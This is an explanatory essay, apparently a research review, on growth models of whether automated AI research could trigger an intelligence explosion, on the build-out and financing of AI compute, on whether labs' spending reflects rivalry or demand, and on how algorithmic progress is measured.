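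Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors put *φ* well below 1. Those industries have kept growing steadily only by employing more and more researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find a value below 1, so a lab with a fixed staff and no help from AI should expect its percentage gains to shrink.

### Adding AI to the research

The next version of the model adds a research loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and AI then helps people find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop.

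If 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency makes AI 2 percent more capable, and each extra 1 percent of capability adds 0.3 percent to the improvement researchers make in a year, then 1 percent more efficiency adds 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 percent to yearly improvement. The two elasticities multiply because efficiency affects improvement through capability, so if either is zero, efficiency gains don't feed back into further improvement.

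Existing algorithms still affect the search for new ones directly, as in the 1995 model, so *φ* has to be added to the strength of the loop. Progress accelerates by itself when the total exceeds one:

*φ* + (elasticity of capabilities to efficiency × elasticity of improvement to capabilities) > 1

If *φ* is 0.5 in the example, the total is 1.1. A 10 percent rise in efficiency then leads to about 11 percent more improvement a year, so the growth rate slowly rises. If the second link had an elasticity of 0.2 instead of 0.3, the total would be 0.9 and growth would slow, though less quickly than without AI.

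AI can therefore make researchers much more productive without setting off an acceleration. In this model, even fully automated research leads to an intelligence explosion only if the feedback loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to one.

### Adding money and data

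The models described so far hold the supply of chips fixed. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop in which more capable AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more compute and data. "Output" can mean a country's GDP or one company's revenue. The loop already operates at the company level, although investors still finance most of what the labs spend.

The money can go into training the next AI model or into research, and each route has its own product of elasticities. After adjusting for diminishing returns, the growth model adds these products to the strength of the core loop, and the total must again exceed one for acceleration. Loops that are each too weak can therefore cause acceleration together, as with strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 1.1.

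The economic loop is slower than the research loop, because a lab can adopt a better algorithm much faster than anyone can build a data centre. It may also be weaker for the industry than for a single firm. One lab can buy more chips without raising their price much, but if every lab tries to at once, some of the money will go into higher prices until chip makers expand production.

Data can also grow with use. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), data makes AI better at tasks it already performs and lets it take on new ones. Even when the model economy ends up fully automated, progress slows towards the end, with labour's share of tasks shrinking by a smaller percentage each year. Output can still grow explosively if the economy also keeps adding capital.

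### A rough calibration

To compare the core loop with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort. They then rearrange the condition by subtracting *φ* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *φ*:

return to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to efficiency > 1

The return to research is *λ*/(1 − *φ*), which combines the benefit of extra effort with the drag from ideas getting harder to find. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the return is 1 if doubling the research input doubles software efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. When growth is steady, the return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume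 that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of about 1.

For capabilities they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The response of capabilities is about 6.5, meaning that a model gains 6.5 points when its effective compute grows by a factor of 2.72, or about 4.5 points when it doubles. The condition then becomes

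1 × response of research effort × 6.5 > 1

so the response must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One more ECI point would have to bring about 15 percent more research effort. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so a switch from the older model to the newer would have had to make the company's research about 15 percent more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI brought engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. By the end, engineers at Anthropic were reporting in a company survey that AI had made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points. On these numbers, the strength of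 the core loop is about 0.56, a little over half the threshold. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required productivity to rise nearly 12-fold.

Several of the inputs are weak. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely too high because it rests on the engineers' own impressions. The figure also describes only people's work, while research progress depends on experiments too. Both problems suggest that the true response is below 9 percent.

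The estimated return to research could be too low or too high. Labs have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024, so recent gains in algorithmic efficiency are hard to estimate. One estimate of the efficiency gain for AI development as a whole is tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold 7 percent, which the 9 percent estimate would exceed. But research effort may have grown faster than the calibration assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would be about 23 percent.

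The figure of 6.5 comes from models trained with different amounts of compute. Using it here assumes that a gain in algorithmic efficiency improves a model as much as an equal gain in training compute, which may be false if progress depends on scale. The result that AI is below the threshold is therefore a reasonable best guess, but a plausible change to one number would reverse it.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the response of research effort. An older study implies that one ECI point is worth about as much to a lab as running 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes to inference compute gives the response. Even at 30 percent, inference would need to take up about half of all research spending to reach the threshold. At 15 percent, even spending the whole budget on inference would fall just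 short. The labs don't publish this share.

The paper predicts that the response will rise, because a given gain in capability now helps researchers more than it used to. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which could do almost nothing useful in a lab. An average over 16 points can hide such a change. If the uplift grew to 1.5-fold over the first ten points and then to fourfold over the last six, the average would still be 9 percent a point, but each of the last six would have brought more than 16 percent, which is already above the threshold.

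This calibration leaves out the economic loop. As an illustration, suppose that compute makes up two thirds of research spending, and ignore data. The loop would then supply the missing 0.44 if each ECI point let a lab spend about 4 percent more on compute. That is a modest increase, but nobody has a reliable figure for the real one. This kind of acceleration would also depend on chip makers and power companies continuing to expand, so a limit on chips could interrupt it.

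### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The loop could also weaken as AI takes over more of the research, because something AI can't supply may become scarce. The most widely discussed candidate is compute for running experiments. A lab might run a million AI researchers and still have too few chips to test their ideas.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments. They estimated *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, firms use *σ* percent more compute per employee. When *σ* is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run. When *σ* is below 1, the inputs are complements, and extra thinking achieves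 less and less without extra experiments.

If AI could do everything human researchers do and the stock of chips were fixed, the condition for acceleration would depend on *σ*. In the table, *γ* is the weight of compute in research when *σ* is exactly 1.

| Thinking and experimental compute | Condition for acceleration | Example: *φ* = 0.5, *λ* = 0.7, *γ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (*σ* above 1) | *φ* + *λ* > 1 | 1.2, accelerates |
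| Borderline (*σ* = 1) | *φ* + (1 − *γ*)*λ* > 1 | 0.85, slows down |
| Complements (*σ* below 1) | *φ* > 1 | 0.5, slows down |

If the inputs are complements, acceleration requires *φ* above 1. A constant number of human researchers could then have caused it without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, and the labs used far more of it per employee. In the simpler of their two models, these data give a *σ* of 2.58, which would make compute and thinking strong substitutes.

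The other model uses the number of experiments nearly as large as the lab's best AI models, rather than raw compute. Those AI models grew faster than chips became cheaper, so each large experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. The labs nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily do without such experiments. The estimated *σ* in this model is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if *σ* is zero, no amount of thinking can make up for missing experiments.

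The data aren't sufficient to determine which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experimental compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute at every lab. That assumption holds constant the number of large experiments, which is one of the quantities the second model needs to measure. It also puts the same compute figures on both sides of the second regression, so the close fit is only weak evidence for the model. The simpler model has problems too, as its estimate falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020 and to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently.

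The pace of research depends heavily on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the result at full size, a lab can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would use. A fixed advantage like this speeds up research but doesn't change the condition for acceleration. That condition would change only if AI kept getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests.

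Ho and Whitfill blame flawed data and models for much of the disagreement among experts and call for experiments. A lab could give its research teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option: asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers would also matter outside the labs, because if experiments are hard to replace, whoever controls the chip supply could still hold back AI development after AI had taken over the research.

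### A million researchers at once

Even with plenty of chips, AI researchers might duplicate each other's work, and two teams that discover the same algorithm are no more useful than one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that most growth models allow progress to become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at the same time. In his example, no number of engineers can double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence.

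In Trammell's model, research is limited either by the number of researchers or by "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing up their work and combining the results, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. If these tools improve at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual results hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may still come but will take longer, and if they improve more slowly still, automation raises the growth rate only once. He still thinks that automated research would probably lead to an explosion, and AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people because they can share code and notes instantly. He argues that past growth rates can't be used to predict when it would happen, because until now a shortage of researchers has usually limited research more than a lack of these tools.

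### Narrow and broad capabilities

The core loop requires AI to get better at AI research, which may happen without AI getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce most of the economic value. An AI system could become very good at making training code run faster, where a computer can check each attempt within minutes, but remain poor at managing a hospital ward, where results take months to show and are hard to measure.

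In that case algorithmic efficiency would accelerate while the economy hardly changed. The acceleration would probably reach mathematics and most programming too, because answers in those fields are also easy to check. It would do less for the economic loop, since customers who run hospitals or building sites would have little reason to pay more. Narrow progress may still help elsewhere, since a system used only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn new jobs from a few examples.

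A shortage of data could cause such a split, because good examples of messy work are harder to collect than programming problems. Researchers disagree about how much a lack of data limits AI. Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Others find that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the data they have, which would make a shortage less likely.

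Uneven AI skills can also make an acceleration short-lived. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute by 45 percent. Making it a thousand times as efficient cuts the total by just under 50 percent, which is the limit. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

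Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, finds that such limits apply to research in general, from cancer drugs to software design. In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. A benchmark score measures only AI's productivity, and only on the tasks in the benchmark.

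### If AI did all the research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic about how fast AI would improve. They imagine AI that can do all the work of AI research while the stock of chips stays the same. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many AI researchers on its chips. Progress accelerates if the return to research is above 1. Eth and Davidson conclude that it probably is, because software has improved faster than research effort has grown. They accept that scarce experimental compute and long training runs would slow progress, but think labs could find ways around both.

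This is compatible with the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes labs where people still do much of the work. In those labs, a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about 0.56 percent. If AI did all the work and thinking could replace experiments, the same gain would raise research effort by at least 1 percent. AI could therefore be below the threshold today and above it after full automation.

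They differ more on the return to research, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 1. Under full automation, that is the boundary between progress speeding up and slowing down, so a small error in either direction would change the outcome. The need for experiments could matter even more. In the borderline case in the table above, if thinking made up only a third of research effort, the return would have to exceed 3 for progress to speed up.

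*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the stock of chips is fixed. Its model has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if software research couldn't do so alone.

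In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. A singularity in such a model is a date at which output becomes infinite. Real output can't become infinite, so the date is better understood as the point at which growth becomes too fast for the model to describe.

Bottlenecks don't change this result as long as AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses another model to show why that condition matters. In this model, better technology lets AI do more research with each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Because the tasks are complements, speeding up the automated ones helps less and less unless the human share also keeps shrinking. However, the model covers only how AI replaces human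 thinking and leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

Charles Jones, whose 1995 model is the starting point for most of this work, and Christopher Tonetti are more sceptical. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they studied how automation has contributed to growth in the United States and found that it helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. The tasks that remain with people become "weak links" that hold back growth even after machines have taken over most of the others. Davidson and colleagues would agree that weak links slow growth, but they disagree with Jones and Tonetti about how quickly AI will remove them. Decades of ordinary automation may be a poor guide to how quickly that will happen.

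Automating production may matter more than automating research. Trammell and Korinek conclude in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that fully automated production would greatly raise economic growth by itself, because machines could then build more machines. Automated research would bring this change sooner but might not be enough to cause it.

Several of these papers share authors. Halperin, Trammell, Whitfill and Wu all helped write the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which also builds on the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. Where the papers agree on the form of the condition, they do so partly because they use the same equations, so their agreement adds little evidence that the equations describe AI research correctly.

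## How much computing power is being built, and whether firms are reacting to rivals

In the growth models, the modeller chooses the supply of chips. AI developers seldom publish how much compute they actually have, but Epoch AI estimates how fast it is growing from records left by chip makers, cloud companies and builders. Some of these records also show what companies spend, and can be used to examine whether firms build because their rivals do.

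### Counting chips and data centres

Chip sales give the broadest picture of how much computing power is being built. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* presents a database of estimated sales for each type of AI chip, based on financial reports and company disclosures. Newer chips are much faster than older ones, so the researchers express the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

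Chips take weeks or months to install, so more have been sold than are in use. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two.

Individual data centres are visible from space. AI chips turn their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment around a building shows roughly how much power the computers inside can use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

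IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing hardware. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Permits for backup diesel generators are another check, since developers often buy enough generators to run the whole site.

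Analysts using this method mistook one type of cooler for another at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, and first estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for its size. About 80 percent of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The database covers roughly 46 percent of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent.

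Announcements are a much poorer guide. The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises the data-centre industry, cites a count of 25 GW of new American projects in the last quarter of 2025, about half the previous quarter's total. Capacity under construction in North America's main markets was only 6 GW, slightly less than a year earlier. Several of the largest AI sites are outside those markets, so the decline doesn't mean AI construction shrank.

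### How fast compute is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

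The capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity rose 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The first figure accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. An agent's model has to keep rereading a long record of what it has done, so a chip that fetches data faster can run more agents even if it does no more arithmetic.

Training compute has also grown faster than the supply of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (range: four to six). Data on the leading companies' models have been scarce since early 2025, so nobody can be sure that the trend has continued.

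Labs can increase their computing power faster than the chip supply grows only by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These total 6.1 million, less than two fifths of the 16 million probably in operation. The rest went to smaller developers, image generators, social media recommendation systems and other uses.

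This leaves the leading labs some room to grow, but not for long. Suppose two labs have 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. They will have about 40 percent after two and a half years and more than 80 percent after five. From then on they can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require world spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, which would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

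The largest AI data centers now use as much electricity as a big city such as San Diego, which draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first at about 1,037 MW. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 follows with 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. The order of the top two is uncertain because the gap between them is much smaller than the usual error. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 MW in Wisconsin in 2028.

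Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since 2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven months. Computing capacity grows faster because newer chips perform more computation per watt.

### What labs do with their compute

A lab's total computing power is a poor guide to the size of its training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so they include projections for the last months of the year.

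Researchers can estimate the cost of a final training run, the one that produces the released model, by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly price per chip. For example, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $350 million. Each of these numbers is within the range the researchers considered plausible for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period.

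The final training runs for all the models OpenAI released in that period cost about $500 million, or a tenth of what the company spent on research and development compute. The rest paid for experiments, for generating training data and for models that OpenAI never released.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that disclosed their costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs took about 12 percent of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model whose cost is very uncertain. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation performed than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

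If most of the cost lies in finding out what works, followers can copy the leader cheaply, which makes an innovation race less likely. Followers would then probably spend a larger share on final runs than the leader. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to support a conclusion.

A lab can use less compute for a training run while spending more on research and development compute overall. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI notes that its projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Serving customers also took up a larger share of OpenAI's compute, as research and development went from nearly three quarters of its compute spending in 2024 to about half of its compute in 2025.

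### What the build-out costs and who pays

A data centre with one gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, including about $26 billion for servers and networks. Four companies do much of the buying. In February 2026, *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (Day and Bang, 2026) put the four companies' forecast capital expenditure for the year at about $650 billion, about 60 percent more than in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracked how the forecasts changed.

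| Company | Forecast for 2026 in January and February | Forecast for 2026 in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Some of the money goes to higher prices rather than more computing power. A note from the Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as an increasingly tight constraint. Memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent by 2026.

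*The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) reports that business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings equalled 2.5 percent of US output in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024. Epoch AI gives a lower figure, 1.4 percent for the first quarter, partly because it counts only the spending on computers that exceeds the earlier trend. Much of the equipment is imported, so neither figure shows how much this investment adds to American production.

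Until recently, the cloud companies could pay for all this from their existing businesses. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was growing by about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow was growing by 23 percent. If both trends held, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, it did at Amazon, Google and Meta. Over the previous twelve months, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together still had $62 billion left after capital expenditure, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

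The companies have raised money from outside investors. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, an Italian news report, says the five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, also raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder. For comparison, the four companies in the table spent more than $515 billion on capital projects in those nine months.

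Labs have less cash than the cloud companies and rely more on their suppliers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt financing a build-out that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders.

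Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5 percent on the unprotected part, which also ranks lower for repayment. Google gave similar support for about $15 billion of loans to build the data centres.

The researchers conclude that a lack of finance is unlikely to stop the build-out soon. But these deals concentrate the risk. If Anthropic's business failed, Broadcom would both lose a large customer and owe money to that customer's lenders.

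Long contracts also make the build-out harder to slow. In October, Google reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments. Even so, Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that financial analysts expect the largest cloud companies to spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and roughly the same every year until 2030. If they are right, the leading labs will use up their room to grow, and spending won't double each year as it would need to in order to replace that room.

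### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker, worked out a mathematical theory of arms races between the two world wars. In his model, each side adds to its weapons faster when the other side has more of them, and more slowly when its own stock is already a heavy burden. Each side also has motives that have nothing to do with the other's weapons. Applied to two AI companies and their chips, the equation for company A is

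yearly change in A's stock = *k* × B's stock − *a* × A's stock + *g*

Here *k* is how strongly A reacts to its rival, *a* is the drag from costs and replacing old chips, and *g* is A's independent motive, such as customer demand. Company B has an equation of the same form.

Suppose the two companies are identical, with *a* = 0.5 and *g* = $10 billion a year. If neither reacts to the other (*k* = 0), each ends up with chips worth 10/0.5 = $20 billion. If *k* is 0.3, each company buys more because the other does. Both stocks still level off, but at 10/(0.5 − 0.3) = $50 billion, two and a half times as much.

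If *k* is 0.6, the reaction is stronger than the drag, so the buildup keeps accelerating. Each company adds $20 billion of chips a year when each has $100 billion, and $30 billion a year when each has $200 billion. For unequal companies, the buildup keeps accelerating if the product of their two reaction strengths is greater than the product of their two drags.

The reaction can also be negative. A cloud company that sees a rival build a huge data centre may expect rental prices to fall and so build less itself. This is normal competitive behaviour, but an arms race requires a positive *k*.

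Measuring *k* is difficult because stronger reactions to rivals and higher customer demand can lead to the same final stocks of chips. Suppose both companies in the example start with $50 billion of chips and end up with $100 billion. They may have begun to react more strongly to each other, raising *k* from 0.3 to 0.4, or customer demand may have doubled, raising *g* from $10 billion to $20 billion a year. Richardson fitted his theory to the arms budgets of Europe's two main alliances from 1909 to 1913. The fit was impressive, but many other theories could also fit five years of rising budgets.

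### Rivalry or rising demand

Amazon, Google and Meta each raised the midpoint of their spending forecasts by 10 to 12 percent between the start of the year and October. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Day and Bang, says that the companies see AI compute as a "winner-take-all or winner-takes-most" market and that "none of them is willing to lose". Such rivalry would explain the similar increases, but so would a general rise in demand or in the price of memory.

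There is good evidence that demand has risen. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft's cloud revenue had grown by 48 percent in a year, and Google's had more than doubled. The hourly rental price of AI chips rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. If the companies had been building mainly to match each other, with too few customers, rental prices should have fallen.

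Still, some of the customers are competing labs, and their rivalry can look like ordinary demand to the companies that rent them chips. If OpenAI rents more chips from Microsoft because it fears competition from Anthropic, Microsoft sees only a customer who wants more chips. This rivalry probably can't explain most of the build-out, since the five leading labs used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but their share has been growing.

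SpaceXAI's rental deal with Anthropic is also hard to explain as part of a pure arms race. It covers the whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Google guarantees loans for data centres that Anthropic will use to compete with Google's own models. SpaceXAI and Google evidently expect to gain more from Anthropic's business than they lose by strengthening a rival.

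Anthropic's spending doesn't follow its rivals' closely. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that some companies were taking too much risk, and two months later that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than others. Its annualized revenue then rose from $9 billion to more than $47 billion by May 2026, and its quarterly compute bill reportedly doubled between the first and second quarters. By the third quarter, the bill was nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The increase looks more like a response to customers than to OpenAI, although Anthropic had announced its $50 billion build-out before its revenue surged.

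OpenAI, on the other hand, has presented compute to investors as a way to beat a particular rival. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that the company emphasized how much more compute it had than Anthropic. Meta's spending also fits the racing account fairly well, since Meta expects its Muse AI to become profitable only after large gains in efficiency. But a company may also accept early losses to enter a market it expects to be valuable, whether or not it fears a rival.

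Investors have often objected to the spending. Day and Bang report that Microsoft's results in January 2026 set off the second-largest one-day loss of market value of any stock. In October, Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 percent and Amazon's by about 7 percent after they reported results. Both companies kept their forecasts for 2026 and said they would spend more in 2027.

This persistence may mean that managers fear falling behind more than they fear their shareholders, or that they know more about future orders than shareholders do. The share prices also fell for other reasons, such as slower growth in Google's search business. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, defended the spending as a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity that would not wait 25 years. His defence fits both explanations, since an opportunity may be brief because customers are in a hurry or because a competitor will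 take it. Executives also have a reason to cite demand when they justify spending to shareholders, even if they privately worry about rivals.

A shortage makes the two explanations even harder to separate. When chips and memory are scarce, a company that expects more customers has to order before its rivals do, and each large order gives the others a reason to order sooner. Rising demand can therefore create rivalry where there was little before, which in Richardson's terms means that *g* and *k* rise together.

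To measure the reaction separately, researchers would need an event that changed one company's capacity but not demand. Microsoft came close to providing one in October, when it cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. If the other companies were building mainly to keep up with Microsoft, they could have cut their own spending slightly. Amazon and Google kept their forecasts, and Meta raised the lower end of its range. But the cut was less than 3 percent of Microsoft's budget, the companies all reported within days of each other, and customers whom Microsoft couldn't serve may have gone to Amazon or Google. A larger interruption to one company, such as an export rule or a town refusing a data centre, would make a better test if researchers could compare its rivals' orders before and after.

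## How fast algorithms improve, and how much of it depends on scale

Analysts can count chips from sales records and satellite images, but they have no comparable records for algorithms. Researchers therefore measure algorithmic progress by estimating how much of the improvement in AI models came from extra training compute and attributing the rest to better algorithms. Economists measure productivity growth in a similar way, as the growth in output that remains after accounting for extra workers and machines. In AI, the remainder also includes better data and any errors in the estimate, which is one reason published figures range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

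### Measuring what compute doesn't explain

Suppose a lab trains several models of different sizes with the same methods and data, and finds that ten times as much compute raises the score by 4 points. A year later, a new model uses ten times as much compute as the largest of them and scores 7 points higher. The extra compute accounts for 4 of the 7 points. Gaining the other 3 with the old methods would have required another 10^(3/4), or about 5.6, times as much compute, so algorithmic efficiency has grown by that factor.

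The result depends heavily on the first step. If ten times as much compute had raised the score by only 3 points, the remaining 4 points would be attributed to algorithms. That gain would be equivalent to using 10^(4/3), or about 22, times as much compute.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) shows this problem with real models. It uses the scale that became the Epoch Capabilities Index and measures the effect of compute within three families of Meta models, where the models in each family share the same methods and data. On average, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year. Using each family alone, the estimates were fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold. The third was higher because extra compute improved that family's models less, so more of the overall progress was attributed to algorithms. With statistical uncertainty included,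 the estimates range from no progress to 50-fold a year.

Most estimates also assume that all labs have equally good algorithms at any given time. If the labs with the best algorithms also train the largest models, these estimates attribute some of the gains from algorithms to compute. If labs that are short of chips make up for it with better algorithms, the error goes the other way. Anson Ho of Epoch AI wrote in 2026 that, because of this bias, true progress could be as much as nine times slower than an estimate he had helped to produce.

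### From 3-fold to 60-fold a year

That estimate came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which is still the usual starting point. They analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold in total. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore contributed about 60 percent of the growth in effective compute and algorithms about 40 percent.

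The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then use post-training to teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems, and much recent progress has come from this stage. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also estimates about threefold a year, using data that include some of the gains from post-training. No estimate captures all of these gains, because labs publish little about the compute they use for post-training.

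*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined the prices that companies charged for using AI models between April 2024 and October 2025 with the amount of text each model needed to read and write to complete a benchmark. The price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of cheaper chips and tougher competition. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so they should sell for little more than they cost to run. After the researchers also divided out the fall in hardware prices, a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about threefold a year remained.

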